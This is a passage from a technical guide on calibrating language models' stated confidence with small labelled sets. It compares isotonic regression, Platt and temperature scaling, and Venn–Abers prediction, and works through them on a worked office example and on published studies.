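For scores that vary continuously, a rough calculation gives the rate. Suppose the true accuracy rises by $V$ in total over the range of scores, and the map splits $n$ labels into $m$ equal blocks. Each block's accuracy has a standard error of about $\sqrt{\sigma^2 m/n}$, which grows with $m$. The true accuracy varies by about $V/m$ within a block, which shrinks with $m$. The two errors are equal when

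$$m = \left(\frac{V^2 n}{\sigma^2}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad \text{and each is then} \qquad \left(\frac{\sigma^2 V}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The error therefore shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many labels. PAV achieves this rate without anyone choosing $m$. The worst-case bound in Guntuboyina and Sen's review is the square of this expression times a constant, plus a smaller term. The review also shows that the error at a single point is larger where accuracy rises steeply and shrinks faster, like $n^{-1/2}$, where accuracy is flat. *On risk bounds in isotonic and other shape restricted regression problems* (2013) had already shown that the method adapts in this way without prior knowledge of the shape.

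Any method that assumes only a rising curve is limited to the same slow rate as PAV in the worst case. *Sharp oracle inequalities for Least Squares estimators in shape restricted regression* (2015) notes that earlier work proved matching lower bounds, up to logarithmic factors. A faster worst-case rate requires assuming more about the curve's shape.

Stated confidence takes few values, which makes the problem easier. A level with $n_k$ answers and true accuracy $p_k$ contributes $p_k(1-p_k)$ to the expected weighted error of the raw accuracies, however many answers it has. This is at most ¼. By the projection inequality, isotonic regression does no worse, so with $K$ levels

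$$\text{root-mean-square error} \;\le\; \tfrac12\sqrt{K/n}.$$

With a fixed number of confidence levels, four times as many labels halve the limit on the error. For six levels, the limit is 0.16 with 60 labels and 0.08 with 240. Guntuboyina and Sen's bound for a curve with $K$ steps has an extra logarithmic factor because it allows for steps at unknown locations. Here, steps can only fall between the confidence values that the model states.

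At 60 labels, though, having few levels helps less than the two rates suggest. If accuracy rises by 0.475 over the range, as in the office's map, the formula for $m$ gives about four blocks, which is the number in that map. A continuous score would have produced a map about as coarse. By the same rough formula, resolving all six levels takes about 230 labelled answers, and the faster rate brings a clear advantage only beyond that point.

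The limit of $\tfrac12\sqrt{K/n}$ is also an average over answers. The models in Dai and Wang's study stated one of three confidence values for most of their answers, so a small labelled set can be enough to estimate accuracy fairly well at those values and still contain only one or two answers at each of the others.

### A thousand labels or fifty

Older advice was to use far more than 60 labels. In *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2012) calibrated the scores of boosted decision trees, which combine hundreds of small classifiers. They varied the labelled set from 32 to 8,192 cases on eight problems, with ten trials each. Isotonic regression did worse than Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter S-shaped curve, when the labelled set was smaller than "about 2000 cases". They attributed this to overfitting.

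The figure of 2,000 labelled cases marks where isotonic regression overtakes Platt scaling, not where it starts to help. The paper reports that calibration improved the boosted trees' probabilities even with very small labelled sets. The comparison also favoured Platt scaling, because boosting distorts scores into the S-shape that Platt scaling assumes. In the same paper, with only 1,000 labelled cases, isotonic regression did somewhat better than Platt scaling for naive Bayes, bagged trees and several other methods whose errors had a different shape.

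Wu and colleagues provide the closest evidence for stated confidence. They fitted isotonic maps for GPT-oss-120b on short factual questions, using labelled sets of different sizes, and tested each map on 1,000 other questions. GPT-oss-120b scored −0.66 before correction on their answer-or-abstain measure, which gives zero to a model that always abstains.

| Labels | ECE | Answer-or-abstain score |
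|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.9% | −0.072 |
| 25 | 13.7% | −0.016 |
| 50 | 6.3% | −0.000 |
| 100 | 9.3% | −0.005 |
| 250 | 6.7% | 0.000 |
| 500 | 6.0% | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 6.0% | −0.000 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that 50 to 100 labels are nearly as good as 1,000. The table supports this, but the best result is easy to achieve. The model got only about 12% of these questions right, so a map that gave every answer a probability of zero would have had an ECE of about 12% and an answer-or-abstain score of exactly zero. The maps from 10 and 25 labels did worse than that on both measures, and the maps from larger sets did no better on the answer-or-abstain score. Fifty labels were enough to learn that nobody should act on this model's answers to such questions. The worse result at 100 labels is probably due to which answers happened to be in the set, so any single row is weak evidence.

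Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) found in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* that 50 randomly chosen examples greatly improved calibration on three sets of mathematics problems. They calibrated the token probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B's final answers, not its stated confidence. The hardest set, GSMHard, needed the fewest labels. They explain that a small sample from an easy set consists mostly of confident right answers, so it contains few of the errors that would reveal overconfidence.

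The size of the original error probably matters more. A labelled set can correct an error in average confidence only if that error is large compared with the sampling noise. A gap $\Delta$ between average confidence and accuracy $p$ reaches twice its standard error at about $4p(1-p)/\Delta^2$ labels. For the published results, the table below uses the uncorrected ECE as the gap.

| Model and task | Accuracy | Gap | Labels needed to see it |
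|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b, SimpleQA | 12.0% | 58.5 points | fewer than 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSMHard | 35.0% | 62.2 points | fewer than 5 |
| The office's model | 60.0% | 26 points | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.4% | 16.6 points | 22 |
| GPT-oss-120b, MedQA | 91.0% | 2.6 points | 485 |

A sample's accuracy is noisier on GSMHard than on GSM8K, but GSMHard needs fewer labels because the model's error there is nearly four times as large.

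When a model states the same confidence for every answer, isotonic regression can only correct the average. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026), GPT-4o-mini stated a confidence of 1.000 for every ticket and classified 45.9% of them correctly. Isotonic regression replaced 1.000 with 0.480, the accuracy on the labelled set, and the ECE fell from 0.541 to about 0.02.

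Calibrating on a small labelled set can make scores worse if they are already close to the correct values. *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (2026) calibrated ratings of art critiques instead of probabilities of being right, but the fitting problem is the same. The uncorrected ratings had a mean absolute error of 0.454. Over 30 random draws of 50 labels, isotonic regression raised the error to 0.461 on average. The average error was 0.445 with 100 labels and 0.443 with 200, and the spread between draws shrank from 0.023 to 0.010 as the number of labels grew.

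Khan and Misri's classifier fell between these cases. It was overconfident for some groups and underconfident for others, by 5 to 22 points, and its probabilities were nearly continuous. Isotonic regression needed 80 labels per group, more than any other method they tried, to cut the average calibration error by about a third.

The old advice and the new results are broadly compatible. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana measured the small differences that remained after both methods had removed the gross error. Wu and colleagues started with an error of almost 60 points, and nearly any correction would have removed most of it. If a first batch of 30 answers shows a gap of 20 points or more, as it probably would for the office's model, 50 to 100 labels are a sensible basis for a calibration map. If the gap is under five points, the office would need several hundred labels to improve on the model's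 stated confidence, and until then it might do better to leave it unchanged.

### Which answers to grade

Grading answers takes much longer than generating them, so the office can collect several hundred answers with their stated confidence and then decide which to grade. The simplest choice is to grade a random sample, which gives each confidence level labels roughly in proportion to how often the model states it. This is close to the best allocation if the aim is a low average error.

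But the office may want to skip the check on answers stated at 100%, provided that at least 60% of them are right. The interval from 0.47 to 0.997 is too wide to show whether they are. If the office grades 32 more answers at this level and 28 are right, the total becomes 35 out of 40 and the interval narrows to 0.73–0.96, which is entirely above 60%. Only 8 of the first 60 answers were at 100%, so finding 32 more by random grading would take about 240 answers.

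Choosing which answers to label by their stated confidence does not bias the accuracy at any level, as long as the choice within each level is random. The selection then depends only on $c$, so the chance of a right answer given $c$ stays the same. But it does change the weight each level gets when PAV merges levels. Suppose instead that only 20 of the 40 answers at 100 had been right. PAV would then merge 100 with 90 and 95, and the raw counts would give 40/72, or 0.556. In normal use, 8 of every 60 answers are at 100, rather than 40 of 92 as in the labelled set, so each of the 40 should count as one fifth of an answer. The merged block's value is then 24/40, or 0.600. In scikit-learn, these weights go into `sample_weight`.

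Choosing answers by whether they are right is a different matter. Ma and colleagues suggest, as a question for future work, that sampling more of the incorrect answers might make calibration more efficient. If the office keeps a share $r_1$ of the right answers and a share $r_0$ of the wrong ones, then at every level

$$\text{odds of being right in the sample} = \text{true odds} \times \frac{r_1}{r_0}.$$

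If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 65 are right, the calibration map should turn 90% into 0.65. But if the labelled set includes 60% of the wrong answers and only 20% of the right ones, it has 21 wrong and 13 right, and the map gives 0.38. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) describes a similar distortion in classifiers, which greatly overpredict one outcome when many cases of the other are removed from their training data.

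Weights can undo the bias if the office knows what share of the right answers and what share of the wrong answers it sampled. Each right answer counts for 1/0.2, or 5, and each wrong one for 1/0.6, or about 1.67, which restores the original 65 right and 35 wrong. But the method saves the office no grading, because someone has to grade an answer before anyone knows it is wrong, and there is no reason to leave a graded answer out of the fit.

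The office is more likely to be tempted to add a file of known mistakes, such as answers that customers complained about. Nobody knows what share of all errors such a file contains, and that share may well depend on the stated confidence, if customers are slower to question an answer that sounded certain. The office therefore can't rely on weighting the examples to remove the bias. The file is useful for understanding how the model goes wrong, but the office should keep it out of the labelled set.

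All the intervals above assume that the answers are independent, an assumption that repeated questions can break. If the office asks 15 questions four times each and the correlation between correctness labels for the same question is 0.5, its 60 grades give only as much information about overall accuracy as 60/(1 + 3 × 0.5), or 24, independent ones. Sixty different questions would take more work to grade but give 2.5 times as much information.

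## Other corrections and when they do better

The isotonic map for the office's 60 answers has four separate values, each fitted to its own small group of graded answers. A map with a fixed shape has fewer values to fit, and every graded answer helps determine all of them, so it can work with fewer labels if the shape is roughly right.

### Four maps on the same 60 answers

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling work on log-odds. The log-odds of a probability $c$ are $\mathrm{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, which is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts log-odds back into a probability.

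Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant $T$:

$$g(c) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{logit}(c)}{T}\right), \qquad T > 0.$$

A value of $T$ above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%, and a value below 1 pushes it away from 50%. Platt scaling has a slope $a$ and a shift $b$:

$$g(c) = \sigma\bigl(a\,\mathrm{logit}(c) + b\bigr).$$

With $b = 0$, this is temperature scaling with $T = 1/a$.

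Histogram binning sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence and replaces each answer's confidence with the accuracy of its bin. The number of bins has to be chosen beforehand, as *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out. The corrected probability can also fall from one bin to the next higher one.

| Map | Fitted values | Assumption |
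|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | One factor corrects all log-odds, and a stated 50% is already right |
| Platt scaling | 2 | The true log-odds are a straight-line function of the stated log-odds |
| Histogram binning | One per bin | Accuracy is about the same throughout a bin |
| Isotonic regression | One per block | Accuracy never falls as stated confidence rises |

The next table shows all four maps on the office's data. Temperature and Platt scaling minimize log loss, with 100% capped at 99% because the log-odds of 100% are infinite. The two bins are 50–80% and 90–100%.

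| Stated confidence | Accuracy | Temperature ($T = 4.1$) | Platt ($a = 0.46$, $b = -0.59$) | Two bins | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.450 | 0.400 |
| 70 | 0.333 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.450 | 0.400 |
| 80 | 0.500 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.450 | 0.500 |
| 90 | 0.650 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.675 | 0.625 |
| 95 | 0.583 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.675 | 0.625 |
| 100 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.675 | 0.875 |
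| Brier score | 0.220 | 0.229 | 0.225 | 0.229 | 0.221 |

Isotonic regression necessarily has the lowest Brier score of the four maps, because it minimizes that score on these same answers among all non-decreasing maps, and the other three are non-decreasing. Platt scaling comes close with only two fitted values. The two maps differ by less than 0.06 at every confidence level, far less than the uncertainty from 60 labels.

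Platt scaling depends on the stated confidence values, not only on their order. If the office capped 100% at 99.9% instead of 99%, the fitted probability for that level would rise from 0.82 to 0.87. Verbal labels make this worse because someone would have to choose a number for "likely" before fitting.

The fit takes a few more lines in Python, reusing the arrays from the isotonic example:

```python
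from sklearn.linear_model import LogisticRegression

c = np.clip(level / 100, 0.01, 0.99)
x = np.log(c / (1 - c))
X = np.concatenate([x, x]).reshape(-1, 1)
y = np.repeat([1, 0], len(x))
w = np.concatenate([right, total - right])

platt = LogisticRegression(C=1e6).fit(X, y, sample_weight=w)
platt.predict_proba(x.reshape(-1, 1))[:, 1]   # 0.36, 0.45, 0.51, 0.60, 0.68, 0.82
```

The large `C` almost removes the penalty that scikit-learn applies to the slope by default. With very few labels, it is safer to keep the penalty. If some level of confidence separates all the right answers from all the wrong ones, the best-fitting slope has no limit. Even when the separation is only nearly complete, a simple fitting routine can diverge, and Khan and Misri saw one slope reach 79,820. The slope can also be negative when stated confidence carries little information, and the map would then reverse the order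 of the answers.

### Why no temperature can fix some models

In the table above, temperature scaling gives answers with a stated confidence of 70 a probability of 0.55, although only a third of them were right. No other value of $T$ would have brought that probability below 0.5. Shen proves that this limit makes temperature scaling useless for some models.

Suppose that every stated confidence $c_i$ is above ½ and that the model's accuracy, $\mathrm{acc}$, is below ½. Then $\mathrm{logit}(c_i)$ is positive, and it stays positive after division by any $T > 0$. Every corrected probability $\hat c_i$ is therefore still above ½, and so is their average. The ECE adds up the gaps between confidence and accuracy in each bin without letting positive and negative gaps cancel, so it is at least as large as the overall gap:

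$$\mathrm{ECE} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat c_i - \mathrm{acc} \;>\; \tfrac12 - \mathrm{acc}.$$

A model that is right 25% of the time and always states more than 50% confidence will have an ECE above 0.25 at any temperature. Platt scaling avoids this problem because a negative $b$ can move every probability below 50%.

The result applies to a single stated number. Temperature scaling was designed for classifiers that give a probability for every option, where a high temperature spreads the probability evenly. With twelve options, the top probability can fall as low as 1/12, so the limit at ½ no longer applies. A user who has only "90%" in the text can't use this version because it needs the probabilities of the other options.

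### Eleven models, two benchmarks, 200 labels each

Shen compared temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression on the stated confidence of the eleven small models described earlier. The questions came from ARC-Challenge (grade-school science) and a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA. Each model ran on a laptop at a sampling temperature of zero, which makes its replies as repeatable as possible. Shen fitted a separate map for each model and benchmark on 200 graded answers. For temperature scaling, Shen used the temperature between 0.1 and 100 that gave the lowest ECE on those answers.

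Before running anything, Shen found that the correct option came first in all 817 TruthfulQA questions, so a model that always chose the first option would have had a perfect score. After Shen shuffled the options, that strategy got 24.8% right. Without the shuffle, a bias toward the first option would have inflated a model's accuracy, and Shen would have fitted the calibration maps to false labels.

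The table gives the ECE on the test questions before correction and after each method.

| Model | ARC: raw | Temp. | Platt | Isotonic | TruthfulQA: raw | Temp. | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.497 | 0.168 | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 | 0.050 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.210 | 0.139 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.412 | 0.101 | 0.116 | 0.071 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.229 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.389 | 0.052 | 0.059 | 0.064 |
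| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.043 | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.211 | 0.080 | 0.030 | 0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0.101 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 0.546 | 0.240 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.539 | 0.254 | 0.073 | 0.082 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.240 | 0.110 | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.425 | 0.089 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.164 | 0.114 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.401 | 0.055 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Gemma3-1B | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.675 | 0.278 | 0.088 | 0.053 |
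| Gemma3-4B | 0.224 | 0.038 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.541 | 0.104 | 0.091 | 0.096 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.262 | 0.066 | 0.085 | 0.028 |
| Average | 0.266 | 0.110 | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.420 | 0.135 | 0.071 | 0.063 |

Gemma3-1B answered 25.5% of the ARC questions correctly, so by Shen's proof no temperature could bring its ECE below 0.245. Temperature scaling reached 0.262, while Platt scaling reached 0.030 and isotonic regression 0.028. In eight of the 22 cases, the best temperature was at the limit of 100. Based on the published accuracies, five of these eight were within one percentage point of the bound and the other three were 1.5 to 3.0 points above it, although Shen writes that all eight were within one point.

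Shen also writes that Platt scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration in every row and beat temperature scaling throughout. Neither claim matches the table. Qwen2.5-14B's calibration on ARC got worse, going from 0.023 to 0.028 with isotonic regression and to 0.033 with Platt scaling. Temperature scaling beat both methods on TruthfulQA for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.1-8B.

The result for Qwen2.5-14B is to be expected, because an accuracy of 91.8% measured on 200 answers has a standard error of about 0.019. An error of 0.023 could hardly be detected with the labelled set, let alone corrected. Isotonic regression had a lower ECE than Platt scaling in 12 cases, a higher one in seven and the same in three. Most of these differences are too small to matter, so the experiment gives no strong reason to prefer either method.

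*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a similar gain from isotonic regression, which reduced the ECE of verbal confidence from 0.16–0.27, depending on the model, to 0.005–0.032. Token probabilities were the better signal before correction, but their ECE after temperature scaling was 0.03–0.11, so verbal confidence was better once both were corrected.

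### Low ECE can flatter a map

The base-rate predictor would probably have matched the best maps for the weakest of Shen's models. Gemma3-1B's stated confidence on ARC had an AUROC of 0.516, so it gave a map almost no information about which answers were correct.

Among the 21 classifiers for tabular data in *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026), a dummy that always predicted the average had the best mean rank on a calibration index related to ECE. But on log loss, only three of the real classifiers tended to do worse than the dummy.

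Proper scoring rules give a fairer comparison of maps. Manokhin and Grønhaug applied several corrections to all 21 classifiers and measured the average change in each score. Isotonic regression lowered the Brier score by 3.7%, almost as much as the best method's 4.1%, but slightly raised the log loss. Platt scaling lowered log loss by 9.8% on average but helped in only about half of the cases. Beta calibration, which adds a third parameter to Platt scaling so that the curve can bend differently at its two ends, lowered log loss by 13.7% and helped in 67% of cases. The best classifiers often got worse after any correction, partly because the labelled set took some of their training data. A language model is already trained, so its user does not lose training data this way.

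*CalArena* (2026), a benchmark that Khan and Misri describe as about 2,000 experiments on tables and images, found that smooth maps did better than maps built from bins. Binning scored well on ECE but poorly on the Brier score. Calibration with splines, which are smooth curves made of joined polynomial pieces, did much better than isotonic regression.

These benchmarks are evidence against isotonic regression as a general-purpose method, but they apply only partly to stated confidence. A step function loses information when it gives one probability to thousands of distinct scores, but much less information can be lost with six confidence levels. The problem with log loss still applies, because it comes from blocks in which the answers were all right or all wrong.

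### How many labels each map needs

Khan and Misri compared the maps on labelled sets of increasing size. Their classifier, Laya, outputs a probability for each option rather than stating its confidence in text. They tested it on 1,065 synthetic items, such as support tickets, and fitted a separate map to each group of items, defined by question type and number of options. Before correction, the ECE averaged 0.143 over the groups. The table shows how many labels per group each method needed to bring this below 65% of its original value.

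| Map | Labels per group |
|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 10 |
| Platt scaling | 20 |
| Histogram binning | 40 |
| Isotonic regression | 80 |

The order matches the number of fitted values, but temperature scaling had an unfair advantage because it used the probabilities of all the options, while the other three maps used only the highest. A stated confidence is a single number, so temperature scaling would lose that advantage, and it also could not move a confidence from one side of ½ to the other.

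Temperature scaling needs few labels, but Platt scaling overtook it at 40 labels per group. With 320, Platt scaling reached an average ECE of 0.046, against 0.078 for temperature scaling, which had stopped improving. In a separate comparison on all the data, the four maps had held-out Brier scores between 0.169 and 0.173, compared with 0.184 before correction. On that measure, correcting the scores at all mattered far more than the choice of map. The isotonic map's log loss, however, was 0.570, clearly worse than the 0.508 to 0.534 of the other three.

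Splitting the questions into groups made a bigger difference than the choice of map. Laya was overconfident by 22 points on questions with eleven or more options and underconfident by 5 points on those with three to five. A single temperature for all questions could not correct both errors, and the ECE over all the items rose from 0.073 to 0.173. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, also found that separate Platt maps for clusters of similar tasks did better than one shared map. They corrected token probabilities, and they ruled out histogram binning and isotonic regression because software engineering benchmarks are usually too small for them. Platt scaling fits only two parameters per group, so the office's 60 answers might just be enough for two Platt curves, though they would be too few for two isotonic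 maps.

### Repairing isotonic regression for small samples

The office can keep isotonic regression and move its most extreme values away from 0 and 1. The simplest way is the clipping described earlier, and Khan and Misri suggest a range of 0.02 to 0.98. Clipping doesn't account for the number of labels, so a confidence level with one right answer out of one gets the same 0.98 as a level with 200 out of 200.

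Pseudo-counts take the number of labels into account. The office adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each block, so that a block with $r$ right answers out of $n$ gets

$$\frac{r+1}{n+2}.$$

For the top level, 7 out of 8 becomes 8 out of 10, so the probability falls from 0.875 to 0.80. A perfect 8 out of 8 would give 0.90 instead of 1, and a single right answer would give 0.67. The formula pulls each value towards ½. Counting the two imaginary answers as 1.2 right and 0.8 wrong pulls the values towards the office's overall accuracy of 0.60 instead, and gives 0.82 for the top level. Small blocks move further than large ones, so the new values can be out of order, but running PAV once more restores the order.

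A smoothed fit replaces the steps with a more gradual curve. One way to produce it is to draw 60 answers at random with replacement from the 60 labelled ones, fit an isotonic map to them, repeat this several hundred times, and average the maps. The average of non-decreasing maps is also non-decreasing. Because squared error is convex, the averaged map's Brier score on any test set is no higher than the average Brier score of the separate maps. Smoothing helps most with levels near a jump, where changing one or two answers can move a level into a different block.

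Venn–Abers prediction is the repair with the best theoretical support. Vovk and Petej (2012), in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, start from the fact that the grade of a new answer is unknown but can only be 0 or 1, and they try both. As the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) sets out, the method runs isotonic regression twice for each new answer:

1. Add the new answer to the labelled set as if it were wrong, fit the map, and read off its probability $p_0$.
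2. Add it as if it were right, fit again, and read off $p_1$.

Suppose that the office's model gives a new answer with a stated confidence of 100%. Counted as wrong, it brings the top level to 7 out of 9, so $p_0 = 0.778$. Counted as right, it brings it to 8 out of 9, so $p_1 = 0.889$. If the office needs one number, Vovk and Petej recommend for log loss

$$p = \frac{p_1}{1 - p_0 + p_1},$$

which here is 0.889 / 1.111 = 0.80. That is exactly the result of the pseudo-count. The two methods always agree when adding the new answer does not change which levels belong to the block.

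They differ when the new answer has a confidence level that is missing from the labelled set, as in the last three rows of this table.

| Stated confidence | Isotonic, with interpolation | $p_0$ | $p_1$ | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or 70 | 0.400 | 0.364 | 0.455 | 0.417 |
| 80 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.545 | 0.500 |
| 90 or 95 | 0.625 | 0.606 | 0.636 | 0.618 |
| 100 | 0.875 | 0.778 | 0.889 | 0.800 |
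| 30 (not in the labelled set) | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.455 | 0.313 |
| 85 (not in the labelled set) | 0.563 | 0.455 | 0.636 | 0.538 |
| 99 (not in the labelled set) | 0.825 | 0.606 | 0.889 | 0.693 |

Interpolation converts a stated 99% to 0.825 without indicating that no graded answer supports that value. Venn–Abers prediction returns two widely separated probabilities, 0.606 and 0.889. It uses only the order of the confidence levels, so it also works for verbal labels.

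Vovk and Petej prove that if the answers are independent and come from the same distribution, the member of the pair that matches the true grade is perfectly calibrated, even with a tiny labelled set. But nobody knows the true grade in advance, so the guarantee is useful only when $p_0$ and $p_1$ are close together. The pair is also much narrower than a confidence interval because it shows only how far one more answer could move the fit. For the top level, the pair runs from 0.78 to 0.89, while the 95% interval for the accuracy runs from 0.47 to 0.997.

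In their experiments with nine data sets and six classifiers, plain isotonic regression had an infinite log loss every time. Venn–Abers prediction or a faster version of it had the lowest log loss on eight of the nine data sets. They fitted the isotonic maps to the same cases as the classifiers, which makes overfitting more likely. Manokhin and Grønhaug fitted the maps to separate data, and Venn–Abers prediction still lowered log loss the most, by 14.2% on average.

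With very few labels, $p_0$ is close to 0 and $p_1$ is close to 1, so the formula returns a value near ½. *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a way of combining $p_0$ and $p_1$ that returns the overall average instead. That is a better default for the office, because its overall accuracy is the one figure it knows fairly well. Both methods need very little extra computing, since six confidence levels take only twelve fits, and the office can store the results in a table.

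### Training the model to state corrected values

A user who can change the model's weights can also train it to state the corrected confidence itself. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, did this with Google's Gemini 1.0, which is now long out of date. They asked the model whether each of its answers was true and used the probability it gave to the word "true" as the raw score. They corrected this score with isotonic regression, translated it into a phrase using Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey, and fine-tuned the model on answers followed by these phrases.

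The researchers fitted the isotonic map on 2,000 examples for TriviaQA, 1,000 for AmbigQA (using only its unambiguous trivia questions) and 100 for TruthfulQA. The fine-tuned models' confidence phrases were well calibrated on the first two sets. On TruthfulQA, the correction was too weak to produce good training examples, so they dropped it. The small labelled set may explain this, but the raw scores were also much worse there, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

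Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, sampled 100 answers to each question and used each answer's share of the samples as its raw score. They fitted an isotonic map from these shares to correctness on 20,000 questions, sorted the mapped scores into five labels from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", and fine-tuned the model to add the label to its answer. The fine-tuned model needs only one reply per question.

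For Llama-3B on questions about social situations, the AUROC was 0.784 with the isotonic step, 0.680 without it, and 0.545 when the model was simply asked for its confidence. An isotonic map can raise the AUROC by merging levels that are out of order, but it never reverses the order of two answers, so a gain this large probably has another cause as well. Most likely, the correction spread the answers more usefully over the five labels, which gave the model better examples to learn from. Training also lowered the same model's accuracy on MMLU, to 53.2% from 61.3% with the simple prompt.

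Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, left out the calibration map and trained directly on graded answers. Their method looks at the probability $q_i$ that the model assigns to each confidence value $i$ from 0 to $N$ and minimizes

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2,$$

which is the expected Brier score of the statement the model is about to make. The loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the value nearest to its true chance of being right. As with the reinforcement learning reward described earlier, the training signal for each value is proportional to the probability the model already gives it, but here the computer calculates the signal exactly instead of estimating it from samples.

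They trained on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which require several steps of reasoning, and tested on HotpotQA and four other datasets. The table gives averages over all five.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

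The fall in ECE is unimpressive for 2,000 labels. Shen's isotonic maps reached an average ECE of 0.051 with 200, although Shen fitted each map to labels from the same benchmark used to test it. The rise in AUROC is more valuable because it means the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than before.

Li and colleagues also trained Llama to rate the answers of GPT-4o, whose weights they could not change. The average ECE was 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence, and the AUROC rose from 0.595 to 0.628. An office with a few thousand graded answers could do the same, but the gain in AUROC is small for so much grading.

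### Which correction to use

The cut-offs below are rough, because no published experiment compares all these methods on the stated confidence of the same language model.

| Labels and purpose | Correction |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 30 labels | The overall accuracy for every answer if the gap is plain, otherwise none |
| 30 to 100 labels, numerical confidence | Platt scaling |
| 30 to 100 labels, verbal labels | Isotonic regression with pseudo-counts, or Venn–Abers prediction |
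| More than 100 labels | Platt scaling or repaired isotonic regression, whichever has the better Brier score on separate answers |
| Probabilities available for every option | Temperature scaling from about 10 labels per group, Platt scaling from about 40 |
| Thousands of labels, access to the weights, and confidence that ranks answers poorly | Training |

The intended use can matter more than the number of labels when choosing a correction. If false certainty would do serious harm, Venn–Abers prediction is the safest choice, because its combined value is never exactly 0 or 1. If the office wants to choose among many thresholds for deferral, Platt scaling has an advantage because it keeps all the confidence levels separate, while isotonic regression merges some of them.

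With 60 numerical answers, the office should start with Platt scaling. It corrects a stated confidence of 100% to 0.82, close to the 0.80 from Venn–Abers prediction. Both are more believable than the 0.875 from plain isotonic regression, which is based on eight graded answers.

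## What the corrected probabilities can and cannot do

With Platt scaling, the office reads a stated 100% as 82% and a stated 70% as 45%. These figures are much more realistic than the model's own, but they add no information to the stated confidence. They improve decisions that depend on the size of a probability but can't improve those that depend only on which answers rank highest.

### The order of the answers stays the same

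Suppose the office passes an answer on when its corrected probability is at least $\tau$ and sends the rest to a clerk. Coverage is the share of answers it passes on, and the error rate is the share of those that are wrong. Shen proves that a strictly increasing map leaves every achievable pair of coverage and error rate unchanged. If $c^*$ is the lowest stated confidence for which $g(c^*) \ge \tau$, then

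$$\{i : g(c_i) \ge \tau\} = \{i : c_i \ge c^*\}.$$

A strictly increasing correction keeps the answers in the same order, so a threshold on the corrected scale selects the same answers as some threshold on the raw scale, and the AUROC doesn't change. Temperature scaling is always strictly increasing. Platt scaling is too if its slope is positive, as it was in all 22 of Shen's combinations of model and task.

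The office's 60 graded answers allow six cut-offs.

| Pass on answers stated at | Answers passed on | Wrong among them | Still possible after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 (13%) | 1 (12.5%) | Yes |
| 95 or more | 20 (33%) | 6 (30.0%) | No |
| 90 or more | 40 (67%) | 13 (32.5%) | Yes |
| 80 or more | 50 (83%) | 18 (36.0%) | Yes |
| 70 or more | 56 (93%) | 22 (39.3%) | No |
| 50 or more | 60 (100%) | 24 (40.0%) | Yes |

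No calibration map can add a row to this table. If the office wants to pass on half its answers with an error rate of 10%, it needs a confidence signal that better separates right answers from wrong ones. Grading more answers would only make the estimates in the existing rows more precise.

Isotonic regression can merge confidence levels, which leaves fewer thresholds to choose from. It gave 90 and 95 the same probability, so no threshold on the corrected scale can separate them. In Shen's study, it reduced the number of confidence levels from an average of 20.2 to 5.3. Where only one level remained, the options were to pass on every answer unchecked or to check them all.

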